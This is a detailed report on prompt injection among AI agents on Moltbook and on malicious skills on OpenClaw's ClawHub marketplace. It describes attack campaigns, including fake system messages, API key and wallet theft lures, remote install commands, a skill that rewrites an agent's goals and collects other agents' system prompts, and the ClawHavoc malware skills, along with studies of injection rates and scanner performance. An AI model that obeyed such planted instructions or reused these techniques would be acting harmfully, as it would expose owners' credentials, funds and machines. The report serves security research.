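# Prompt injection between AI agents on Moltbook and similar agent networks

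## How Moltbook puts other agents' text in front of an agent

Moltbook is a social network where AI agents write the posts and people, officially, only watch. Like Reddit, it has topic communities, called submolts, where accounts post, comment on one another's posts and vote on them. An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out with tools such as a browser, a command line or a messaging account. Many Moltbook agents run on their owners' computers, with access to email, files and passwords.

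Security researchers took an interest in Moltbook within days of its opening in January 2026, because an agent that reads strangers' posts is vulnerable to prompt injection, which is text written so that a model treats it as instructions. The attacker can inject text directly, by talking to the model as its user, or indirectly, by placing it in content the model reads while doing something else, such as a web page, an email or a Moltbook post. An indirect attacker does not need to access the victim's machine or know whose agent will read the text.

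The weakness arises because a language model receives all its input as a single sequence, its context. That sequence includes the owner's standing instructions, the owner's latest message and whatever the agent has just fetched from the internet. Developers mark where each part begins and train models to give the owner's part more weight. But the marks are themselves part of the input, and a well-written post can sometimes override the trained weighting. The programmer Simon Willison, in *Moltbook is the most interesting place on the internet right now* (2026), wrote that the latest models had become better at spotting and refusing malicious instructions but were still far from guaranteed safe.

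### OpenClaw and Moltbook

Many of the agents on Moltbook run on OpenClaw, open-source software that the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger first published in November 2025 and that was previously called Clawdbot, then Moltbot. It runs in the background on the owner's machine and takes requests through ordinary messaging apps. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar et al., 2026), a study of 1.3 million Moltbook posts, divides OpenClaw's design into three parts. A gateway manages connections and runs the tools. Skills are add-on text files of instructions, often with scripts, that the agent loads and follows. The heartbeat is a scheduler that wakes the agent at intervals to work through a checklist. Owners can get skills from ClawHub, a public marketplace, and agents connect to Moltbook through a skill.

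Matt Schlicht opened Moltbook on 28 January 2026. He had an AI assistant build it and said publicly that he wrote none of the code. The site's own count of registered agents rose from 32,912 on 30 January, when Willison captured the home page, to 1.5 million within days. By March the site claimed 2.8 million agents, of which owners had verified just under 200,000 through X accounts, according to Tom's Guide's *Meta just snapped up Moltbook, the ‘Reddit for AI’*.

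Researchers who counted only active accounts got much lower figures. Zerhoudi and colleagues found 120,811 authors between 27 January and 9 March, with at most 33,790 active on any one day. In *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026), Garcia and two co-authors counted about 185,000 active agents in a larger collection of over 4 million posts.

Meta announced on 10 March that it had bought the site, as Sriram (2026) reported for Reuters in *Meta acquires AI agent social network Moltbook*. Meta did not disclose the price. Schlicht and his co-founder Ben Parr joined Meta's Superintelligence Labs. OpenAI had hired Steinberger the month before. DigitalToday reported that Moltbook's revised terms set a minimum age of 13 and make users fully responsible for what their agents do, whereas the earlier terms had made the agents responsible for posts. The site was still running under Meta's ownership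 in late 2026.

### One cycle, step by step

The owner starts the process by messaging the agent a link to Moltbook's skill file. The agent downloads that file and its companion files, registers an account, and sends back a claim link. The owner then confirms ownership by email and with a public post on X. Following the skill file, the agent also adds an entry to its heartbeat checklist, a text file on the owner's machine. The entry requires that, whenever enough time has passed since the last visit, the agent fetch an instruction file from Moltbook's server, follow it, and record the time.

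Published accounts disagree about how long an agent waits between checks of Moltbook. *I pretended to be an AI agent on Moltbook*, from the security company Tenable, gives four hours. *Turning Moltbook Into a Global Botnet Map*, from researchers at the agent-security company Zenity Labs, gives 30 minutes. Both figures were correct when the researchers looked, because the interval changed from four hours to 30 minutes on 5 February 2026, as Zerhoudi and colleagues found by comparing archived copies of Moltbook's files. Agents that joined before then had the four-hour interval saved in their own checklists, so some may have continued to use it.

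OpenClaw's heartbeat is a separate setting. Its default is also 30 minutes, or an hour in some setups that use Anthropic's models, according to the technical appendix of *Agents of Chaos* (2026). Owners can override all of this. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) describes agents that were woken every 20 minutes and given a checklist the researchers wrote.

When the agent wakes, it fetches the instruction file and follows it. In the version that Zenity Labs examined, the agent checked its private messages, then requested the 15 newest posts from its personal feed, the 15 newest from the whole site and the 10 that the site ranked as "hot". Each visit therefore returned up to 40 posts, with a good deal of overlap, and the default interval allowed 48 visits a day. Some of the hot posts had stayed on that list for more than 17 days, so an agent could read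 the same text hundreds of times.

Each of those posts enters the same context as the owner's instructions. The agent then responds, usually with a comment, a vote or a post of its own, but nothing in the cycle restricts it to Moltbook's functions. If it has a command line and an email account for its owner's errands, it can also use them while reading the feed. The central criticism in *Lessons from Moltbook and OpenClaw*, by the AI security company Irregular, is that OpenClaw treats every command the model processes as the user's wish and has no layer that separates the owner's prompts from instructions picked up outside.

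### Two ways in for outside text

The obvious route is through other accounts' posts, comments and messages, which anyone who can register can write. Private messages are somewhat better protected because an owner must approve a conversation before it starts. Tenable calls an injection sent by private message "direct", but it is indirect under the definition used here because the sender is not the agent's user.

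The other route is the instruction file, which every connected agent has standing instructions to fetch from Moltbook's server and follow. Whoever controls the server controls what that file says. Willison pointed this out two days after the launch and hoped that the site's owner would never turn on its users or be hacked. Irregular compares this to a software supply chain, in which one bad update reaches every customer. An attacker who took over the file could instruct agents directly, without disguising the instructions as a post.

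Zerhoudi and colleagues tried to measure how much the file steers agents by comparing activity before and after six changes to Moltbook's instruction files. Around 1 March, Moltbook told agents not to post merely because time had passed, and daily posts fell from 33,868 to 17,616. Advice to upvote good posts had no visible effect while it was in a reference document. After upvoting became a step in the checklist, the share of comments with upvotes rose from 4.4% to 4.8%.

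These are before-and-after comparisons on a site where much else was changing, and some are weaker evidence than they appear. After the platform added a rule against cryptocurrency promotion in its largest community, the daily number of such posts fell by 83%. But their share of that community's posts fell only from 40.5% to 35.7%, so most of the drop reflects a general fall in posting. The largest drop, 88% in new agents' first-day activity, followed caps on their activity, which can work without the agents' cooperation. The halving of posts in March is better evidence that agents act on what the file contains, though there are only four days of data after the change.

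### The lethal trifecta

An injected instruction can steal information through an agent that has access to private data, reads untrusted content, and can send data out. Willison calls these three conditions the "lethal trifecta", and the theft fails if any one of them is missing.

A Moltbook agent is designed to read untrusted content and to send data out. It can publish whatever it knows in a public comment, and an agent with web access can also send information to an outside server when it requests a page. Joining Moltbook therefore meets two of the three conditions, and the third, access to private data, depends on the owner. Willison noted that people were buying separate Mac Minis so that OpenClaw could not wreck their main computers, but were then connecting it to their private email.

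An agent on an empty machine with no other accounts would fail the test, or nearly fail it. It would still hold its Moltbook API key, a secret string that lets a program act as the agent's account, and whatever it had learned about its owner. Agents gave away details about their owners when asked. Tenable's researcher posted interview questions to other accounts and got back owners' first names, hobbies and, in one case, a mention of cameras in a chicken coop, none of which was sensitive on its own.

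Irregular recasts the trifecta as authority, exposure and action to cover harms other than data theft, such as spending the owner's money, deleting files or sending messages in the owner's name. Some of these actions can't be undone. Irregular also describes how an attack can continue after the post that carried it has left the feed. The heartbeat checklist is a file that the agent can edit. If a malicious post leads the agent to copy a line into the checklist, the agent will read that line every time it wakes and treat it as a standing instruction from its owner.

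Sailesh Mishra and Sean P. Morgan of the security company Palo Alto Networks describe a variant, which appears in Platformer's *Five ways of thinking about Moltbook*. An attacker could split an instruction into several harmless-looking fragments, which the agent stores in long-term memory and later combines. Both arguments are based on how the software works, not on reported cases. The first needs very little to go right, because an agent already edits its checklist when it joins Moltbook.

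### The open database

For Moltbook's first few days, its main database was open to anyone, which made most of these distinctions irrelevant. Researchers at the cloud security company Wiz and the independent researcher Jameson O'Reilly each found the flaw. 404 Media's *Exposed Moltbook Database Let Anyone Take Control of Any AI Agent* first reported it, and Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* describes it in more technical detail.

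The site stored its data with Supabase, a hosted database service, and the database key was visible in the code that every visitor's browser downloaded. This is normal for Supabase if the developer also sets rules for which rows each visitor may see, but Moltbook had none. The key gave access to about 4.75 million records, including 1.5 million API keys for agents, some 35,000 email addresses and 4,060 private conversations. The leak also exposed working keys for OpenAI's services, which agents had shared in a few of those conversations.

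An attacker with a stolen API key could post as any agent on the site, including the well-known ones, and could presumably use private conversations that an owner had already approved. The database also let anyone rewrite any existing post without logging in, which Wiz ranked as a more serious part of the flaw.

Agents may not see an attacker's new post. When Zenity Labs studied the feed some weeks later, spam pushed new posts out of sight within minutes, and a newcomer would have needed roughly 1,100 upvotes in under a minute to reach the top ten. Rewriting a post already at the top would have put the attacker's text in front of thousands of agents under a trusted account's name. Wiz demonstrated this only on posts and did not report being able to change the instruction file.

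Wiz reported the problem at 22:06 UTC on 31 January, and Moltbook closed the tables of keys and owners at 23:29 and the private messages at 00:13 on 1 February. At 00:31 Wiz found that it could still edit posts, and changed one to prove it. Moltbook blocked editing at 00:44 and closed the last exposed tables at 01:00. Wiz could not vouch for the posts, votes and scores from the days before. The Next Web's *Meta has bought Moltbook, the AI agent ‘social network’* reports that human users exploiting the site's weaknesses had staged one of the most famous posts, in which an agent seemed to be rallying others to invent a secret language.

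### Who was posting

The database also showed that about 17,000 people owned the 1.5 million registered agents, an average of about 88 each. The site didn't limit the rate of registration, and the Wiz researcher Gal Nagli told Fortune's Beatrice Nolan, for *Moltbook, the viral social media site for AI bots* (2026), that he could have signed up a million agents in minutes. The site also didn't check that an "agent" was an AI. Tenable's researcher wrote a small program for posting and voting, opened several accounts and passed as a bot.

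Zerhoudi and colleagues conclude that Moltbook had no bot farms, because 99.99% of the 106,916 X accounts linked to agent profiles had exactly one agent. This seems to contradict Wiz's result, but Wiz counted every registration, while Zerhoudi and colleagues counted only profiles with a linked X account. Their data also don't rule out bot farms, since one person can control several X accounts, and 71% of these accounts had neither a picture nor a description. Zenity Labs got around the one-agent rule by creating more accounts, which it then ran from a single OpenClaw installation.

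Even a genuine agent may be repeating its owner's words, because an owner can dictate a post and OpenClaw will publish it verbatim. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) looked for human prompting in the timing of posts. The heartbeat makes an agent left alone post at regular intervals, and human prompting disrupts that pattern. Li concluded that people were behind the overwhelming majority of the viral stories about agents finding religion or turning against humanity.

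Moltbook tightened its checks on 25 February by requiring an account to solve a puzzle, meant to be easy for an AI, before a new post becomes visible. In the following week, the share of posts flagged as spam rose from 8.3% to 15.6%, but the platform loosened its rules on following other accounts at the same time, which makes the puzzle's effect hard to isolate. As *No Agent's Land* points out, a person can solve the puzzle by hand or pass it to a language model. They can then post through an ordinary script. An attacker on Moltbook therefore needs only an account, not an agent, and the agents that read the attacker's post receive it in the same form as any other.

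## Attacks found in Moltbook posts and how common they were

Within three days of Moltbook's opening, accounts were posting instructions meant for other people's agents. Researchers have since searched for this kind of text in several archives of posts and comments, most of them from the site's first weeks. The rates they published range from about 1% to 18%, mainly because they counted different things.

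### What the posts asked for

Some attackers used injections only to seek upvotes and followers. On 31 January an account called thehackerman repeatedly posted a greeting followed by text that imitated a hidden system message. The text instructed any AI agent reading it to upvote the post and follow a second account, Hackerclaw, and listed the requests to send to Moltbook's server. An agent can do this with the access it already has, and its owner may never notice. Enough upvotes could put a post on the "hot" list, which agents fetch on every visit.

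Other posts tried to get API keys. In one example from *When Agents Talk* (2026), a study by the AI security company 10a Labs, the poster said its human shared API keys all the time and then asked readers for theirs. Another post urged readers to cast three upvotes at once. 10a Labs counts this as credential theft because the command used the reader's key, though it seems to have had the agent use its key without giving it away.

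Some requests in the same study could have done more damage. One post offered free access to Claude Opus 4.5, a paid Anthropic model, to any agent that changed its settings to send its model traffic through a stranger's server. That server's operator could read everything the agent sent to its model, including the contents of private files, and alter the replies the agent acted on. Another post invited agents to help build a "hospital gateway" and gave a single command for joining, which downloaded a script from an outside server and ran it on the owner's machine.

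A post seeking testers for a new skill included a command that targeted the agent's own instructions. The command downloaded a file from an outside server into the folder that holds the agent's Moltbook skill, where the agent could load it on later visits. The effect would be similar to the heartbeat edit that Irregular warned about.

The security company Permiso found agents telling others to delete their own accounts, according to SecurityWeek's *Security Analysis of Moltbook Agent Network*. At least one injection was probably a test to find out which agents obey embedded instructions automatically, as Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2026) interpret it in *Agents in the Wild*. It sat in a part of the post that human readers would not normally see, and told agents to reply with a code word and their username. An attacker could use the replies as a list of targets.

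### A bait post and a money-transfer tool

Zenity Labs' *Agent-to-Agent Exploitation in the Wild* describes a multi-step attempt to steal cryptocurrency. An account claimed in a post that its human abused it and that it would share his Ethereum key in revenge. Such a key gives control of the money in a cryptocurrency wallet, so the post was offering readers access to his money.

Agents that went on to the account's other threads found posts with instructions appended. The instructions opened with a tag that marked the text after it as critical. A long payload then told the reading agent to create a skill for transferring cryptocurrency, with the confirmation setting switched off. The account probably needed bait to bring agents to these less visible threads because the routine Moltbook visit fetches feeds, not authors' profiles.

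Zenity Labs thought this bait was less engaging than others it saw, and suggested that it may have targeted agents with cryptocurrency skills. Posts about machine consciousness drew many replies, perhaps because the personality file that OpenClaw supplies tells an agent that it is "becoming someone". Another post claimed that it was already popular, and agents upvoted it. Some commenters called this vote farming and explained why it worked.

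Agents also recognised the cryptocurrency attack. In the comments they analysed the payload, told others not to process the post, and warned that it could spread like a worm. Zenity Labs did not establish that any theft succeeded. A theft would have required an agent to find the payload, treat it as instructions, and have a wallet it could spend from without its owner's approval.

### Early counts

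Riegler and Gautam (2026), of the Norwegian research institute Simula, published the first count on 31 January in *Risk Assessment Report Moltbook Platform & Moltbot Ecosystem*. They examined 19,802 posts and 2,812 comments from the site's first days and, by matching text patterns, found injections in 506 posts, or 2.6%. The account thehackerman had made 60 posts, nearly all identical.

They also found 28 comments with ready-made commands for the reader to run. An account named after Adolf Hitler wrote 17 of them. It told readers that any hesitation was only "trained compliance", then gave them a command to follow the account. Riegler later said that the agents behind the two accounts were acting on instructions and had not come up with this behaviour themselves, according to Simula's *New security risks emerge when AI agents interact at scale*. Riegler and Gautam call the manipulation techniques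 effective, but they had only posts and comments as evidence, which do not show what a reader's agent did on its own machine.

10a Labs examined a much larger set of 228,684 posts made between 28 January and 13 February and classed 18.28% of them as harmful, which does not mean that they all carried injections. A language model first separated harmful posts from benign ones, then sorted the harmful posts into groups. Of the whole set, 12.88% were manipulative, 3.7% were toxic (such as insults and harassment), and 1.48% were malicious (including scams, credential theft and destructive commands). The model classed another 0.22% as harmful but did not sort them into a group.

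Manipulative posts account for 70% of the harmful total. The category covers rhetoric such as excessive flattery, appeals to fear and demands for obedience, and a post can contain such rhetoric without asking an agent to use a tool. Specialists who reviewed about 400 posts disagreed with the model's labels most often in this category, and 10a Labs warns that it may be too broad.

The 1.48% includes ordinary fraud, so it is not an injection rate either. The largest cluster, 6.13% of the malicious posts, advertised a trading-signal scam. The figure also seems to leave out most of the biggest injection campaign in the data.

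### Two accounts and 7,179 posts

Two accounts, thehackerman and Hackerclaw, ran that campaign, and 10a Labs believes a single operator probably controlled both. The accounts made 7,179 posts on 31 January. Of these, 5,295 contained no injection and repeated a slogan about trading karma, Moltbook's term for a user's accumulated votes. Hackerclaw made 4,999 of the slogan posts within one minute. The remaining 1,884 posts contained the fake system message with its request for upvotes and follows.

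Together the posts make up 3.1% of 10a Labs' set. If the model flagged all of them, they account for 17% of the harmful posts, and removing them would lower the harmful share from 18.28% to 15.6%.

The model must have given most of the 1,884 injections a label other than malicious. If it had labeled them all malicious, they would make up more than half of the 3,378 malicious posts and, being nearly identical, would have formed one very large cluster. The largest cluster of malicious posts has only about 207 posts.

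The measured injection rate can also depend heavily on how many of a single campaign's posts a study collects. If Riegler and Gautam had collected all 1,884 of these posts instead of 60, their rate would have been about 11%.

### Why the published rates differ

Zhang and colleagues used the archive that Riegler and Gautam had started, as did *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook* (Manik and Wang, 2026). Keane, a master's student at the National College of Ireland, collected separate data for *Measuring AI-to-AI Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026). Zerhoudi and colleagues have the latest data, up to 9 March.

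| Study | Material | What it counted | Method | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10a Labs | 228,684 posts | Malicious posts, including scams | Language model, with expert review | 1.48% |
| Riegler and Gautam | 19,802 posts | Instructions aimed at reading agents | Text patterns | 2.6% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 137,485 posts and 345,580 comments | Seven types of attack | Text patterns | 3.3% |
| Zerhoudi and colleagues | 394,221 posts and 2,100,589 comments | Malicious items, including scams | Similarity to labelled examples | 7.2% |
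| Keane | 66,419 posts and 70,595 comments | Injections, including persona phrases and marketing | Keywords | 10.07% |
| Manik and Wang | 39,026 posts | Any language that urges action | Word list | 18.4% |

Manik and Wang's figure is close to 10a Labs' 18.28% only by coincidence. They flagged any post containing at least one item from a list that includes "use", "run", "should" and "how to", so a post explaining how to format a file would be flagged. They use the result to measure how often agents share instructions, harmful or not.

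Keane presents his 10.07% as a rate of prompt injection, but it is probably too high. In his first sample, 65% of the hits were attempts to make the reader adopt another persona, and 17% were marketing. Only 168 items, or 0.35% of the sample, were direct commands to carry out a task. A keyword search also has trouble telling an attack from a discussion of one, and Zhang and colleagues found that 13.6% of Moltbook posts touched on security and attacks.

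Keane also miscalculates the rate in his first sample. He gives it as 18.85%, but 4,209 hits in 47,735 items is 8.8%. He reports that the rate nearly halved as the collection grew and attributes the drop to one account that made 27% of the early hits. With the corrected figure, the rate rose slightly. He found lower rates on two other agent networks, 0.5% on Clawk and 2.5% on 4claw, and credits the platforms' design. The difference could equally reflect what their agents talk about.

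Zhang and colleagues label only 3.7% of the attacks they found as prompt injection, which is about one in every 800 posts and comments. However, they put commands for Moltbook's API in a separate category, which holds 61.5% of the attacks. If the posters meant other agents to run those commands, the commands are prompt injections too, and the two categories together make up about 2% of posts and comments, close to Riegler and Gautam's figure. The categories are also loose. One of the study's examples of prompt injection is closer to a bug report, since it describes a flaw in Moltbook's voting system and includes code to exploit it.

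A comparison in *The Moltbook Files* (2026) shows that most Moltbook datasets stop within the first few weeks. Zerhoudi and colleagues covered a longer period, but they classified posts and comments by their resemblance to 44,376 posts that an earlier team had labelled, rather than counting injections. This method marked nearly half of all items on economic topics as malicious, so scams and coin promotion may explain much of the gap between their 7.2% and 10a Labs' 1.48%. There is also some doubt about who assigned the labels. Zerhoudi and colleagues write that two human experts did, but the page for the *Moltbook Dataset with Annotations* credits GPT-5.2.

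Their data confirm that a few accounts produce much of the harmful content. Ten accounts posted 20.5% of all toxic, manipulative and malicious items.

Injections still appear to have been far more common on Moltbook than on the open web. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026), a study of hidden text on the code-hosting site GitHub, cites a survey that found about 15,300 injections across 1.2 billion web addresses, or one in 78,000. Riegler and Gautam found one in every 39 Moltbook posts. The methods differ too much for a precise comparison, but those differences are unlikely to explain a gap this large.

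### How other agents responded

Like Zenity Labs, Manik and Wang found signs of warnings in replies. Cautionary words such as "unsafe" or "risky" were more common in replies to posts that contained instructions than in replies to other posts. This evidence is weak because they had only 5,712 comments, and a reply can use those words to discuss a post's subject without warning anyone about the post.

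Zhang and colleagues classed 7.5% of replies to attack posts as defensive and 4.9% as compliant. Another 17% treated the attack as a philosophical idea worth discussing, and most of the rest were neutral.

Zerhoudi and colleagues, who examined far more comments, found no evidence that agents enforce norms. Only 1,084 of 6.7 million comments had any downvotes. The ten accounts that posted the most harmful content had collected 80,291 upvotes and 218 downvotes. These findings can be reconciled if some agents write warnings but hardly any cast the downvotes that would push a post down the feed. A warning in the comments protects only agents that read it before acting on the post.

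### Readers and obedience

None of these studies could measure how many agents read a given post. Upvotes are a poor guide because the open database left early scores unreliable and the voting flaw apparently let a program cast many votes at once. The top post in Zhang and colleagues' data had 730,718 upvotes, though the archive had only 27,269 agents. Riegler and Gautam report 65,306 upvotes for an anti-human manifesto, while Zhang and colleagues give a score of 190 for a post with the same title and author. Comment counts are little better, since 51% of the comments in Zhang and colleagues' data were exact duplicates.

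The studies also don't show how many agents obeyed the instructions. Even a "compliant" reply doesn't prove that an agent ran a command, because the agent may not have done what it wrote, and an agent can also run a command without replying. Manik and Wang had no data on whether agents carried out the instructions they read, and 10a Labs did not try to measure how many agents the attacks had compromised.

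Leaked credentials might be one sign of a successful attack. Zhang and colleagues found 572 matches for API key patterns in posts and comments. Zerhoudi and colleagues tested the keys they could check in their own collection, including those for cloud and payment services, and none worked. Some were several days old, so their owners may have cancelled them. Neither collection would show an agent sending its key directly to an attacker's server.

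## Malicious skills offered to agents

A post normally leaves an agent's context when the agent finishes its visit to Moltbook, but an installed skill stays on the owner's machine, and the agent loads it again whenever a later task seems to need it. An attacker can therefore gain more from one agent installing a skill than from many agents reading a post. 10a Labs lists efforts to install untrusted skills among the 74 classes of malicious behaviour it found on Moltbook.

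### Why a skill does more lasting harm

At the start of each session, the agent reads the name and short description of every installed skill. When a request matches a description, the agent loads that skill's full instructions and runs any scripts they call for. An attacker who writes a broad description can expect the agent to load the skill many times.

A malicious post works only if the model mistakes it for an instruction, but a malicious skill doesn't depend on that mistake because skills consist of instructions. In *Towards Secure Agent Skills*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain that agents give a skill's text the same authority as their operator's. Once the owner approves a skill, it can also read and write files, download code and open network connections without asking again. In December 2025, researchers used these permissions to run live ransomware through a skill.

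The damage a malicious skill can do depends on the software that runs it. The same file runs in a sandbox on Anthropic's API but can run with all the user's privileges in Claude Code, the company's coding agent. According to Permiso's *Inside the OpenClaw Ecosystem*, OpenClaw agents typically keep their credentials for email, chat and file storage in plain text files. This makes them especially exposed, because one malicious skill can compromise all of those accounts.

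Deleting a malicious skill may not end the attack. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' research team, describes fake "auto-updater" skills that set up a scheduled task on the owner's computer. The task kept contacting the attacker's server after the skill was deleted.

### Skills promoted on Moltbook

The best-documented case involves a Moltbook account called BobVonNeumann, which presented itself as an AI agent and recommended a skill to other agents. In *Built on ClawHub, Spread on Moltbook*, Somalkar and Regalado (2026) of the AI security company Straiker traced the account and the skill to the same operator.

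The operator had published the skill on ClawHub, describing it as a marketplace where agents could trade access to online services. The skill instructed any agent that installed it to save the private key of its owner's cryptocurrency wallet in an unencrypted file, buy a worthless token called BOB, and send all its payments through the operator's servers. The operator also published an image-generation skill, perhaps to make the account look reputable.

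Somalkar and Regalado conclude that a person ran the scheme from behind the agent persona, because somebody had to open the server and marketplace accounts. They write that criminals are already using this kind of attack widely, but BobVonNeumann is the only Moltbook case they describe. They name no victim, and the token's total market value was about $2,400. One of the two payment servers was offline, and the other listed no services.

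The skill stores the wallet key in an unprotected file and does not send it to the operator, but any other malicious program on the machine could read it. The token dates from December 2024, almost a year before OpenClaw, so the operator seems to have been looking for new buyers for it.

Permiso tracked another Moltbook account that ran what Permiso calls "skill fetch" attacks from an outside server. Permiso does not explain how the attacks worked, but the name suggests that the account told agents to fetch a skill file from that server. Such a request would look familiar to an agent that had joined Moltbook by fetching a skill file.

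### The ClawHavoc campaign

Attackers didn't need to promote most known malicious skills on Moltbook, because people and agents could find them on ClawHub. Anyone with a GitHub account at least a week old could publish there, according to *ClawHavoc*, a report by Antiy CERT, the emergency response team of the Chinese security company Antiy. The first malicious skill appeared on 27 January 2026, the day before Moltbook opened. On 31 January, seven accounts uploaded 386 more, including 354 from a single account, hightower6eu.

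The security company Koi (2026) disclosed the campaign on 1 February and named it ClawHavoc. Koi researcher Oren Yomtov and his OpenClaw agent had audited all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub. They found 341 malicious skills, 335 of which appeared to belong to a single campaign.

The skills looked like useful tools. Koi counted 111 for cryptocurrency, 57 for YouTube and 34 for the betting site Polymarket, while another 29 had names that imitated ClawHub's own. The skills' documentation looked professional and was often hundreds of lines long. A prerequisites section stated that the skill would not work until the user installed a helper program, which was malware.

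On Windows, the helper came in a password-protected archive that antivirus software could not scan. On a Mac, the user had to copy a command from a text-sharing site into the terminal. The command installed Atomic Stealer, a program that criminals rent on Telegram for $500 to $1,000 a month. It displayed a fake prompt for the system password, then collected saved browser passwords, login keys for servers, Telegram sessions, documents and data from more than 60 kinds of cryptocurrency wallet. It sent these to the attackers in a compressed file.

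Three of the six skills outside the main campaign did not rely on a fake prerequisite. Two Polymarket tools had a line hidden in working search code that gave the attacker control of the machine when someone ran an ordinary search. The third looked like a weather tool but sent OpenClaw's credentials file to an outside address. An agent could trigger any of these attacks just by using the skill as advertised.

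The number of victims is unknown. Fortune (2026) reported that one of the fake skills reached ClawHub's front page, and Antiy CERT counted 14,285 downloads of 60 packages published by a single account. But download counts are unreliable because attackers can inflate them, as Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues (2026) warn in *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem*, a report from the security company Snyk.

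### Why the totals differ

Koi first found 341 malicious skills among the 2,857 on ClawHub at the beginning of February, or about 12%. By 16 February it had found 824, but ClawHub had grown to more than 10,700 skills, so the share had fallen below 8%.

Antiy CERT's total of 1,184, from 5 February, is the largest but not the latest. It is higher because Antiy CERT searched ClawHub's historical repository, which included packages the site had already removed. Antiy CERT may also have counted several versions of one skill separately.

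Beurer-Kellner and colleagues also searched a historical copy, but reported only 76 malicious skills among 3,984. They counted each skill once, however many versions it had, and included only those they had confirmed by hand. They did not have time to review everything their scanner flagged.

### Did ClawHavoc attack agents or people?

Antiy CERT treats the campaign as a trick on human users, who read the documentation and installed the malware themselves. Unit 42 describes a similar prerequisite as an instruction to the agent. Koi's report, which Yomtov's agent narrates, suggests that both users and agents were at risk. None of the three sources shows how often an agent, rather than its owner, ran the harmful command.

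The same text could work on a person or an agent, because an agent with a command line can carry out an installation step as easily as a person can. But ClawHavoc is better understood as an attack through a marketplace for agents than as an attack between agents, because it did not depend on one agent persuading another. BobVonNeumann's scheme is much closer to an attack between agents.

*MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) is the largest collection of these skills, with 703 malicious examples from ClawHub and its mirrors, each checked by hand. Of these, 607 (86.3%) used a fake prerequisite to hide the attack, and two accounts had published 81%. The concentration is partly due to the search method, since the researchers started with publicly reported skills and then looked for others by the same authors. However, Antiy CERT's count is similarly concentrated, with two accounts responsible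 for 90% of the packages.

Guo and colleagues report that prompt injection was nearly absent from the 703 skills, whereas Beurer-Kellner and colleagues detected it in 91% of their confirmed cases. The gap is largely due to how they classified the skills. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues let one skill count as both malicious code and prompt injection, while Guo and colleagues gave each skill a single main type and classed most of them as code attacks. Yet Guo and colleagues' own example of prompt injection is a skill with a fake prerequisite. Their figures show that few skills relied on injected instructions alone, but the skills they classed as code attacks may also have used them.

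### A skill that rewrites the agent's goals

Of the 703 skills, 12 (1.7%) targeted the agent's own goals, identity or rules. One of them, "moltbookagent", describes the agent as autonomous and sovereign. It includes a script that replaces the purpose stated in the agent's prompt with serving a named person and his project. The script also adds duties, including collecting other agents' system prompts (their standing instructions) and spreading the project to them. Guo and colleagues interpret the skill as an attempt to gain influence on the platform and spread itself.

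Beurer-Kellner and colleagues found the same skill on ClawHub in early February. They reported that the skill put hidden characters into everything the agent sent and tried to persuade the agent to abandon its safety rules, though they saw no malicious action in the usual sense. Neither team reports that an agent passed the skill on.

An owner could have come across such a skill while trying to join Moltbook. A screenshot published by Willison shows the site's home page offering installation through "molthub", another name for ClawHub. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues also found a second malicious skill there with Moltbook in its name.

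### Why scanners miss malicious skills

Scanners built for software packages look for dangerous functions, known malware and suspicious dependencies, so they can miss a plain English instruction to send a private file to a stranger. Prompt-injection filters look for manipulative text, such as a command to ignore earlier instructions, and can miss a harmful script or an ordinary-sounding setup step. It is also hard for these filters to distinguish malicious skills from harmless ones, which are full of instructions too.

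Guo and colleagues tested package scanners and injection filters on 3,944 malicious and 4,000 harmless skills. GuardDog, a package scanner, caught only 15.4% of the malicious ones. DataSentinel, an injection filter, caught 99.7% but also flagged 3,979 of the harmless ones. Combining the two kinds of tool did not help. Among pairs that flagged a skill only when both tools did, those with almost no false alarms caught 5% or less of the malicious ones. A request to install a helper program may be necessary in one skill and an attack in another, and neither kind of tool compares the request with the skill's advertised task.

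Detectors designed for skills do better because many use a language model to read the instructions and code together. The table shows the share of each kind of attack that four configurations caught.

| Detector | Malicious code | Injected instructions | Harmless skills flagged, of 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentry Skill Scanner, full mode | 99.8% | 97.6% | 937 |
| AI-Infra-Guard | 99.2% | 74.8% | 620 |
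| Cisco Skill Scanner, with language model | 96.5% | 83.1% | 1,465 |
| Cisco Skill Scanner, fixed rules only | 46.9% | 18.7% | 384 |

*MalSkillBench* says in its abstract that the strongest detector "collapses" on prompt injection, but these results contradict that. Sentry's scanner loses about two percentage points, while the other tools drop sharply. Sentry's weakness is false alarms. It flagged 23% of the harmless skills, which would mean nearly 16,000 false alarms on a marketplace of 67,000 skills.

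A language model wrote most of the malicious skills in this test (3,214), and Guo and colleagues kept those that passed a check in a sandbox. A skill with injected instructions passed if the agent either obeyed them or noticed and refused them. The test therefore measures how well scanners recognise such skills, not how often the skills succeed.

Some skills can also change after a scan because they fetch their instructions from a server each time they run. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues found this kind of unverifiable outside dependency in 2.9% of ClawHub skills and 21% of the confirmed malicious ones. Moltbook's official skill also fetches its instructions this way.

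### What ClawHub has added

ClawHub first responded by adding a report button and automatically hiding any skill that more than a few users had reported. After the February disclosures it added VirusTotal, a service that runs files through dozens of antivirus engines, and ClawScan, a review by a language model. On 1 June it announced a partnership with NVIDIA, whose SkillSpector tool examines a skill's instructions and the permissions it requests.

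VirusTotal detects the attacks of early 2026 better than it detects attacks in general. In Guo and colleagues' tests, it caught 87.9% of the 703 malicious skills found in the wild but only 21.6% of the full malicious set. It detected nearly all the skills that delivered malware, but only 9.1% of the real skills that stole credentials directly.

Unit 42 found five malicious skills that were still available between February and May, despite the new checks. Two used the ClawHavoc method with a different server and data-stealing program. Another hid its malware in a file with 22 megabytes of padding, which made it too large for many scanners to process. A financial adviser skill steered users to links that earned its publisher a commission. The fifth had many agents pool cryptocurrency in its operator's wallet to create apparent demand for a new token. ClawHub deleted all five after Unit 42 reported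 them.

*ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) reports that in a 31 May snapshot of the whole marketplace, ClawScan classified 206 of 67,453 skills as malicious and another 25,504 (38%) as suspicious. The "suspicious" label means users should review a skill before trusting it, and it covers legitimate skills with broad powers or unclear documentation. Because the warning is so common, many users may learn to ignore it.

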